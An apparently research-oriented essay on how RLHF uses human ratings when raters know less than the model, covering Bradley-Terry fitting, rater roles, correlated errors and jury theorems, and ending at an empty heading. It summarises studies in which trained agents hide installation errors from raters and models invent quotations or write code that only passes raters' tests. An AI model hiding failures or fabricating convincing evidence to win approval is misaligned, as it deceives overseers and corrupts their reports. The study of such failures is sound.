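# Preference elicitation when raters know less than the model

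## How human ratings train a model, and what raters are for

Developers of large language models use human ratings to shape how their models behave. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, and at that stage it continues text without really answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how a raw model and a further-trained one respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names Bush and gives his dates in office in two sentences.

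In part of that further training, people see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the ones they picked. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who compare or score outputs are called raters, though some papers call them "annotators" or "labelers".

Treating a rating as evidence about which output is better assumes that the rater can tell, but models now answer many questions whose answers raters cannot check. How much this matters depends on how training uses the ratings and on what the developer wanted raters for.

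### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

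OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number predicting how raters would score the output. In the last step, the main model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version limited how much the training could change the main model to raise its scores.

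The main model does most of its learning from the raters after they have finished rating. It is trained on the reward model's predictions of what they would have said, so any mistakes the reward model picked up from them carry over into that training.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, where the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model trains on answers that can be checked for correctness, as in mathematics. Ratings are used where answers can't be checked this way, which in his account mostly means style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model but still need the comparisons, which they use to train the main model directly.

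### What the formula lets a rater get wrong

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of outputs A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so a rater should pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 in A's favor gives 95%. Adding ten to both scores leaves these percentages the same because they depend only on the difference, so a score by itself does not measure quality.

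Training uses the formula in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. If raters pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. In practice, nobody collects a hundred choices on each pair. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each because of cost, so the reward model has to do most of the averaging, across similar prompts.

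The formula allows for random mistakes. A rater who picks the lower-scoring output 27% of the time can still fit it. But whenever A has the higher score, the formula puts the chance of choosing A above one half, so it doesn't allow for raters who are systematically wrong.

Suppose A states the correct dose of a medicine, B states a wrong dose in better prose, and 73% of raters pick B. The fitted lead for A is −1, so the reward model scores the wrong dose higher. Ten thousand more ratings from similar people would only make the estimate of −1 more precise.

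Independent errors around a stable preference average out as a preference dataset grows, but a lasting shift in one direction does not, and it ends up in the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about raters who work under stressful conditions. They propose to test the hypothesis that stress shifts ratings this way. The same argument applies whatever causes the shift, and raters who lack the same piece of knowledge are an obvious case.

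One can loosen the formula to allow for slips on even the most obvious pairs. In an early example, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had people compare short clips of behavior, and its fitting procedure assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random. This caps the chance of choosing the better clip at 95%, but the better clip is still more likely to be chosen.

A bigger change gives each rater their own reliability. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a model in which a rater reports a choice drawn according to the scores with probability q, and the reverse of that choice with probability 1 − q. With q at 0.2 and a lead of 1 for A, the rater picks A only 36% of the time, so the model can represent someone who usually picks the lower-scoring option. The paper describes a problem with a closely related model, in which each rater has a trust parameter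 that can be negative. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust parameter leaves the probability of the observed comparisons unchanged, but training on the reversed scores would aim at the opposite behavior. The comparisons can reveal that two groups of raters tend to make opposite choices, but other information is needed to determine which group is right.

A reward model can therefore predict raters' choices very well and still be a poor guide to the truth. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated. When the gap between two outputs' scores implied a 73% chance that crowdworkers would prefer the higher-scoring one, they had picked it about 73% of the time. Yet in a separate test, the researchers'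 reward models strongly preferred a fluent account of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors to an answer that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written both answers by hand, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models, so the example is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Three questions and three roles

The formula also leaves open what the score is a score *of*. Consider three things a user might ask a model:

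- Is this dose of a medicine right?
- Is this phrase offensive?
- Should a patient accept a treatment's side effects for the sake of its benefit?

A developer could collect comparisons on all of these questions through the same interface and fit one reward model to them. But the dose question has a ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the raters. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on how people in some community take it. The treatment question involves facts, such as how common the side effects are and how large the benefit is, but someone still has to weigh them, and the patient has the best claim to do so.

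What a rating contributes differs accordingly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes extension, evidence and authority.

In the **extension** role, the rater tries to decide cases as the designers would if they had time. If the designers disagree with a rating, they can overrule it, because the rater's only task was to reproduce their judgment.

In the **evidence** role, the rater's judgment is a reason to believe something about the world, as with the dose, or about what people believe or prefer, as with the phrase. Designers make a mistake if they discard it merely because they would have answered differently. For facts about the world, the rater needs some credential, such as training or first-hand knowledge. For preferences, the rater can be either a good judge of what the community thinks or one member of a representative sample of it, with no special skill.

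In the **authority** role, a rater's judgment is a reason to act because of whom the rater represents, whether or not it reflects a fact. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature. He does not think a single rater has this authority, but he suggests that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to let their decisions count.

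Coyne argues that people whom a company recruits, pays and instructs can have authority over it, just as governments set up independent agencies and then accept their supervision. This seems right up to a point, but an agency has to remain independent after it first makes a decision the government dislikes, and a developer who can rerun the exercise with new raters has given up little control.

In the treatment question, a patient choosing their own treatment has the authority to weigh nausea against survival, and no sample of other people is needed. A crowdworker who makes that tradeoff for an unknown patient lacks this authority. A panel of patients might have it, to the extent that the panel represents the people who will face the choice.

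### What each role asks of the process

Coyne mainly uses these distinctions for practical purposes. A developer has to choose raters, write their instructions, check their work and combine their answers, and the right way to do each depends on the raters' role.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Agreement with the designers' labels, or between raters | One verdict, with disagreement as noise |
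| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement between raters | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither kind of agreement | The share of raters on each side |
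| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

What counts as a mistake depends on the rater's role. A rater in the extension role makes a mistake when their label differs from the one the designers would give, so it makes sense to test these raters against the designers' own labels. If the aim is to learn how a community takes a phrase, a rater who is offended when others are not has made no mistake. When 60% of a representative sample takes offense, that percentage is the finding, and recording only the label "offensive" discards most of it. Removing dissenters from a group with authority would be worse, because the group's authority rests on its being representative.

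The entry on checking factual evidence deserves some suspicion. Agreement between raters can come from a shared misconception as easily as from convergence on a real standard, which Coyne takes it to suggest. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that quality control based on agreement does not remove shared errors. The case for a single verdict has the same weakness, because it rests on Condorcet's argument that a majority of independent judges, each right more often than not, is more reliable than one judge alone. Five people who have never heard of a drug may not meet that condition when they vote on its dose, even if they all agree, though five pharmacists may well meet it.

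Wording matters because many instructions don't specify the rater's role. A rater told to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" might apply company policy, their own conscience or their guess at the public's view. Coyne suspects that raters interpret their role differently, and that this may partly explain why agreement is often low.

Some of these roles can be combined. If designers only want to get doses right, a rater who extends their judgment should know about doses. But raters cannot both extend the designers' judgment and serve as an authority, because a group that designers have screened for agreement with themselves no longer represents anyone else.

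### Two choices from 2022

InstructGPT is Coyne's leading example of extension. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs. The researchers did the same tasks and set a soft cutoff of about 75% agreement with their own answers on each. They also wrote the instructions and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

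The designers changed the instructions partway through. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This fits the extension role, since the standard was the designers' to change. A few elements fit less well, such as a question asking candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. That question looks more like a search for evidence, and Coyne counts it as a minor inconsistency.

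Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took the opposite approach in the same year, letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They selected workers by reading samples of their conversations with the model, rather than by measuring agreement. They kept people who wrote well, conjecturing that they would also judge well, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lighter checking. When they later compared labels, crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

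A candidate with that figure would have missed OpenAI's cutoff. If the crowdworkers were supplying evidence, as Coyne reads the project, the figure does not show which side was right or what the evidence was about. The workers chose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses, and in a reply about medicine that single choice covers both whether the dose is correct and whether the tone is pleasant. The team did not expect workers to check facts much, and the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, though anyone can test a link in seconds. Checking a dose takes longer and requires knowing where to look.

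OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. That keeps some uninformed ratings out of the data, but the reward model still scores answers to such items by extrapolating from subjects the raters understood.

Raters needed no expertise to spot some of InstructGPT's errors, such as offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Rating is harder when there is a capability gap, the difference between what the model can get right on a question and what the rater can check. If a model can give the correct dose of a drug but the rater cannot check it, it is unclear what the rating adds. If the designers do not know the dose either, they have no judgment for the rater to extend. A rater's own reaction is part of the answer when the question is how their community reacts to a phrase, though a model might predict the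 community's reaction better than any single member could. Patients keep the right to choose their treatment even if a model can give the odds of every side effect, but it is unclear how much that choice should count if the patient has misunderstood the options.

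## When a rating counts as evidence

A rating is evidence that an answer is right if raters are more likely to give that rating when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Being usually correct is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a rater to supply evidence.

### The likelihood ratio

Take two answers about the dose of a medicine, A and B, exactly one of which is correct. An analyst starts with some odds that it is A. If a rater then picks A, the analyst should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

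P(rater picks A if A is correct) / P(rater picks A if B is correct).

If a rater is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct, then a rating in favor of answer A over answer B multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1 − p). At p = 0.8 this ratio is 4, so an analyst who began with even odds ends at 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that A is correct. At p = 0.5 it is 1, so the odds don't change. At p = 0.3 it is 3/7, so even odds become a 30% chance for A and 70% for B.

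Low competence alone does not stop a rater's choices from counting as evidence. When there are two options, a rater who is right 30% of the time gives exactly as much information as one who is right 70% of the time, provided the analyst knows the rater's accuracy and reverses the choices. Such raters are easy to imagine on any subject where a mistaken belief is popular.

A rater can be highly accurate without their ratings being evidence of correctness. Suppose a rater judges single answers and approves 90% of them, whether they are correct or wrong. If 90% of the model's answers are correct, this rater is right about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 are correct and approved, and 0.1 × 0.1 are wrong and rejected). But the likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so an approval is no evidence that an answer is correct. The rater's accuracy would also rise as the model improved, even if the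 rater still couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones.

A rating can also be evidence without changing the decision. Suppose the model picks A, and it is right 95% of the time on questions like this, which gives odds of 19 to 1. A rater who is right 80% of the time picks B. If the model and the rater err independently, the odds on A fall to 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%, and the analyst should still go with A. If additional raters were equally accurate and their errors were also independent, two dissenting raters would bring the odds close to even, and a third would tip them toward B.

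The same test works for questions about what people want, with a different hypothesis. An analyst might be unsure whether 60% or 40% of a community finds a phrase offensive. If a randomly chosen member takes offense, the odds on 60% go up by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The test doesn't apply to the authority role, because when a patient panel votes on how to trade nausea against survival, there is no hypothesis to confirm.

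Four conditions can end the evidence role:

1. Raters are at chance.
2. Nobody knows how accurate the raters are, or in which direction they err, and there is no ground truth to settle it.
3. Raters share their errors, so later ratings repeat the earlier ones.
4. The errors depend on the model, because training selects outputs that raters overrate.

When raters are no more accurate than chance, each rating multiplies the odds by 1, so even a thousand ratings leave the odds unchanged. The other three conditions are harder to spot because the ratings can look normal even when those conditions hold.

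### Accuracy that nobody can check

An analyst rarely knows p. Suppose they are 70% confident that raters get drug doses right 80% of the time, and 30% confident that a misconception has spread and raters get them right only 20% of the time. The probability that a single rating is right is the weighted average, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so its likelihood ratio is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6.

Suppose that 100 raters answer and 80 of them pick A. Either the raters are good and A is correct, or the misconception has spread and B is correct. The split is equally likely in either case, so the analyst's confidence in the raters stays at 7 to 3. It would stay there even if ten thousand raters split the same way. If the analyst had started out evenly divided about the raters, no number of ratings would change the odds that A is correct.

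The reward model with a trust parameter for each rater has the same difficulty, and in both cases resolving it requires information from outside the ratings. Test questions with known answers can provide that information if raters do about as well on them as on the questions that matter. This condition is restrictive when the model knows more than the raters, because the questions with known answers may well be the easier ones.

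Knowing whether raters do better or worse than chance matters more than knowing their exact accuracy, p. An analyst who is sure that raters beat chance, but not by how much, can still learn the correct answer from a large panel of independent raters. With only a few raters, the analyst will know which answer the ratings support, but not whether to trust the panel over the model.

### Errors that raters share

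The case for large panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who proved the first jury theorem in 1785. He considered a choice between two options, one of them correct, and a group that decides by majority vote. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. With 11 raters, the majority is right when at least six are, which has probability

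Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 11. At p = 0.6 this comes to about 75%. At p = 0.4 it is about 25%. With 101 raters the figures are about 98% and 2%. A bigger panel magnifies whatever tendency its members have, so it helps when they lean toward the truth and hurts when they lean away from it.

The theorem requires raters to be independent as well as competent. If all 11 raters copied the dose from the same web page, the majority would be right 60% of the time, as often as a single rater.

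In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) argue that the two premises, that raters err independently and that they are usually right, are hard to justify together. Suppose the web page is right about most drugs but wrong about this one. Across all drugs, raters who rely on it are usually right, but they tend to err on the same drugs. If the analyst considers only this drug and takes the page's mistake as given, their errors may be independent, but the raters are usually wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the theorem's most famous consequence, that huge groups are infallible, is an artifact of unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

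How much more reliable depends on how strongly errors correlate. Suppose n raters each estimate a number, such as a dose in milligrams, and each estimate has error variance v. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of the n estimates has error variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has error variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

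m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation r between raters' errors is 0.3, 100 raters count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3 independent ones. Ten raters count as 2.7, so the other ninety add less than one. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many raters the developer hires. This result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. It applies to numerical estimates and is only a rough guide for votes between two options. It can also overstate the effective number, because r measures how errors vary together from one question to the next. An error that pushes every rater the same way on every question does not affect r.

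Correlations well above 0.3 seem to be common among experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies it cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. Some of this agreement may come from experts being right together, so the figures don't measure shared error alone. But Broomell and Budescu conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) similarly reports that averaging in more professional economic forecasters brings sharply diminishing gains.

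In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, experts' judgments correlate mainly because the information they use overlaps, as when the results of different medical tests tend to rise and fall together. Similar training adds to the correlation by leading experts to weigh the information alike. An earlier analysis they describe suggests that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can add more than one with a better individual record. For a developer who already has five pharmacists from one school, a nurse who has given the drug may add more than a sixth pharmacist.

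The clearest measurements of shared error come from language models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They voted unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. Overall, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

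Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without ground truth. It scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote. This is expected if judges share errors, because a judge who makes the common mistakes agrees with the others and so looks reliable.

People did better on this measure. By a rough estimate, ten human labels were worth between four and six independent ones across three sets of sentence pairs. But the comparison favors people because it treated the majority human label as correct, even if most people misread the sentence. That standard would be fine for a question about how people understand a phrase, but it would hide the error that matters in a question about the dose of a drug.

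Repeating a check that shares a label's bias creates false confidence if the checks are treated as independent. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from preference data. An annotator prefers the longer of two responses, perhaps only because it is longer. The platform asks a second judge whether the label is correct, and then a third, and both approve. If reviewers who also prefer longer responses approve the label 90% of the time whether or not it is right, each approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. But a platform that treats the reviewers as independent and 80% accurate multiplies its odds that the label is correct by 4 after each approval, so ten approvals multiply them by about a million.

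Yang and colleagues prove more generally that when judgments share a persistent bias, treating them as independent can make one arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They propose tracking both explanations for the agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, and using a different kind of check when more reviews cannot distinguish them. For example, someone could relabel the pair without seeing the first label, or it could go to an arbitrator. This works only if the new source lacks the old bias, and there may be no such source for a question that nobody can check.

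A rating can still be evidence when raters share the same errors. If 100 raters are each right 80% of the time and always err together, the first rating has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other 99 add nothing.

### Errors that training selects for

So far the raters' accuracy has been fixed, even if unknown. In RLHF it can change even when the raters stay the same, because training changes the outputs they rate.

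Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers about doses and 30% of wrong ones, so that an approval triples the odds that an answer is correct. Suppose also that the wrong answers they approve are always the convincing ones, and the 70% they reject are always clumsy. Training on these ratings makes the clumsy answers rarer, as the developer intended, but not the convincing ones. Once the clumsy answers are gone, raters approve every remaining wrong answer but still only 90% of the correct ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/1, so an approval is faint evidence that the answer is wrong.

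Raters would give any particular answer the same verdict as before training. But a measurement of their accuracy from before training would no longer apply, and the only visible change would be that they approve a larger share of the answers they see. Actual training may not go this far. Experiments that measure rater error before and after training are needed to find out how far it goes.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of the problem for a rater who sees only part of what an AI agent did. Their setup has four steps:

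1. The agent does something, producing a history s, which is worth G(s) by the rater's own standards.
2. The rater sees only an observation, such as a log file. Several histories can produce the same log, so the rater forms a belief B, which gives each possible history a probability.
3. The rater compares two logs by their expected value under this belief, with the random slips of the Bradley-Terry formula.
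4. The developer fits a reward model as if the rater had seen the full histories.

If each history always produces the same log, then even with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns the apparent value of a history instead of its true value:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ given the log of s) × G(s′), summed over all histories s′.

Training then favors whatever behavior has the highest apparent value on average. Lang and colleagues split the gap between apparent and true value into two parts. A history's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. One of these is always zero. So for any way of behaving, on average,

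apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" defines two failures by comparison with the best possible behavior. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the agent's behavior more than they would the best behavior, and it also looks better to them overall. In overjustification, raters underestimate the agent's behavior less, but it is actually worse than the best behavior because the agent gave up real value to look good. The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

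Their main theorem is that if training on apparent value leads to behavior that is not truly best, and the truly best behavior does not have the highest apparent value, then at least one of the two failures must occur. The trained behavior has higher apparent value and lower true value than the truly best behavior, so by the equation above, its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

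In the running example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then may try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver alone is worth 1, the driver and CUDA together are worth 11, and the driver with a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −4. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the CUDA installation fails, this hides the failure and lowers the total by another point, to −5. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, so a rater who sees that log has to guess which happened.

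The table applies their formulas to two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that such a log hides a failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater thinks that chance is 90%.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value, trusting rater | Apparent value, trusting rater | True value, suspicious rater | Apparent value, suspicious rater |
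|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 5.7 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Honest logging is actually best, but hiding errors looks best to the trusting rater by a wide margin, an example of deceptive inflation, because a hidden failure worth −5 looks as if it were worth 0.4. Honest logging would look better only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

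The suspicious rater causes the opposite problem, called overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the driver, since installing CUDA will probably fail. But stopping looks to the rater like a hidden failure, so training favors trying anyway and letting any failure show. A model would be doing something similar if it padded correct answers with references its users do not want, to satisfy raters who distrust bare answers.

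More suspicion therefore does not solve the problem, since the right amount depends on what the agent does. If a rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves, apparent and true value would be equal on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it is especially so during training, when the agent's behavior keeps changing. Their model of raters leaves out fatigue, carelessness and plain error, so real ratings could be worse than the theory predicts. Their experiments used simulated raters in the same toy settings, so the results confirm the mathematics but are little evidence of how often either failure occurs in deployed systems.

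Skipping the reward model does not help, since they show that the argument carries over to direct preference optimization.

### Modeling what the rater believed

If the problem is that the developer treats ratings as judgments of what happened, one fix is to treat them as judgments of what the rater believed happened. A rater who praises a robot hand for grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of it, has still shown that they value grasping. The developer can learn that preference without concluding that the hand grasped the ball.

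Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases, giving the learning procedure the rater's exact beliefs. It found the truly best behavior in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary training had failed in all four. The remaining failure shows that knowing the rater's beliefs exactly is not always enough. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The procedure can therefore learn from the ratings only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by the rater's belief. A reward that assigns a high value to suppression, and a correspondingly lower value to successful installation without it, fits the ratings just as well as the true one.

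Specifying a rater's beliefs over entire histories is infeasible for anything larger than a toy problem. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, the general properties that a rater cares about. They also no longer require that something be hidden from the rater, who may see a whole output, such as a long mathematical proof, and still lack the competence to judge it. This brings the theory much closer to the case of the rater who can read the dose but cannot tell whether it is right.

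In one account, the value of an output is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater likes or dislikes it. The rater's score is the same sum, computed from the features the rater believes are there. If the developer knows which features those are, the developer can solve for the weights and apply them to the features that are actually there to calculate the output's value.

One of their examples concerns computer code with four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The rater scores four pieces of code, one of which is valid but has a vulnerability that the rater misses. As far as the rater knows, none of the four has a vulnerability, so the scores would be the same however much the rater liked or disliked vulnerabilities. A reward function that favors vulnerable code therefore fits the data perfectly.

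Suppose a fifth piece of code is also valid and vulnerable, but the rater notices the vulnerability. The rater gives it −3 and gives the code with the missed vulnerability 2. The rater saw the latter as merely valid, so validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability must be worth −5. With this one detected case, the developer can correct the score of the code with the missed vulnerability from 2 to −3, even if the rater still misses vulnerabilities.

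In general, ratings cannot identify the true reward if some change to the rater's likes and dislikes would leave every score the same but alter the true value of some output. Lang and Forré show that this cannot happen if the features of every possible output are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater believed they saw. In particular, the rater must at least sometimes believe that each bad feature that can occur is present. Prior knowledge can fill some gaps, but more ratings of the same kind cannot. For example, the developer may know that a rater's dislike of one feature always matches their liking for another.

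The theory makes strong assumptions. The developer must know which features matter, which of them the rater believed were present, and which actually were, and values must add up across features. For the earlier version of the theory, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that exact knowledge of the beliefs would have been enough to determine those values.

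The more serious requirement is that the developer know which features are really present. To correct the score of the vulnerable code, they have to know that it is vulnerable, and to correct an approval of a wrong dose, they have to know that the dose is wrong. The method can recover what a rater wants even from ratings full of factual mistakes, but the developer has to supply the facts, because the ratings are still no better as evidence about which dose is right.

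Lang and Forré propose using a capable AI model's internal activity to stand in for the features that are really present. The internal activity of a second model, adapted to match the rater's view, would stand in for the features the rater believed were present. The developer would fit the ratings to the second model's internal activity, then apply the result to the first model's. Neither model has to use the rater's own concepts, as long as there is a linear translation into those concepts that also respects the rater's beliefs.

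They present this as a preliminary idea, without experiments, and consider the second model the most speculative part. The second model could be the first model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. But its internal activity has to miss what the rater misses, and a model can imitate a person's answers while its internal activity still reflects the truth. If the second model detects a vulnerability that the rater missed, the developer will see the rater give vulnerable code the same score as safe code, and may conclude that the rater does not mind the vulnerability.

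## What experiments show when raters know less than the model

Researchers can measure how far training favors errors that raters miss by having people judge a model's answers from before and after training, on questions with known answers, and counting the raters' mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with a reading task and a programming task.

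### Rater error before and after training

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. The raters judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training.

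Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. It matched raters' verdicts almost as closely as raters matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

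Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. But raters approved more of them, and they made more mistakes in all three setups.

| Setup | Rise in approval (points) | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
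| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

If raters are as likely to misjudge a correct answer as a wrong one, these error rates give the likelihood ratio of an approval. In the first setup, the ratio was 57.1/42.9 before training, or about 1.33, so an analyst who began with even odds would end at a 57% chance that the answer was correct. After training it was 41.5/58.5, or about 0.71, so approval had become evidence that the answer was wrong, and the same analyst would end at 41.5%. In the other two setups, the ratio stayed above 1, but approval lost most of its value as evidence. The ratio fell from 1.45 to 1.07 for reading and from 2.19 to 1.19 for programming.

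The false positive rates suggest that the errors were not symmetrical, but the result for the first setup does not depend on symmetry. After training, raters approved 65.1% of wrong answers. For approval to be evidence that an answer is correct, they would have to approve more than 65.1% of correct answers, and so misjudge fewer than 34.9% of them. The overall error rate of 58.5% is a weighted average of the error rates on wrong and correct answers, so at least 78% of the model's answers would have to be wrong, compared with half for random guessing between two options. This calculation assumes that the false positive rate holds for all of the model's wrong answers.

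Raters also reported how confident they were. After the model's training, they marked more wrong reading answers as correct with 100% confidence. In programming, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that the problems were hard. The payment scheme deliberately discouraged raters from answering "not sure", so these figures aren't real probabilities. Still, giving confident ratings more weight would have given more weight to many of the mistakes in the reading task.

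The outputs show how this happened. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. The earlier version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its argument could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained version argued consistently and invented plausible quotations and statistics. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its code was clearly organized, so its error was easy to find. The mistakes that remained after training were the convincing ones, much as in the invented example of the drug doses.

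Error rose for most raters in all three setups (71%, 76% and 90%), and raters spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so a few gullible or lazy raters do not explain the results. The reward seems to be the cause, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct outputs instead, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the trained model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although it had worked very well on a model with a deliberately planted flaw.

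The experiment is weaker evidence about raters who lack knowledge, because its raters mainly lacked time. In the reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and the reading model dates from 2023, so the numbers aren't estimates for current models. Still, the experiment shows that after fairly ordinary training, a rater's approval can change from weak evidence that an answer is right to evidence that it is wrong.

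### Doctors who write worse answers

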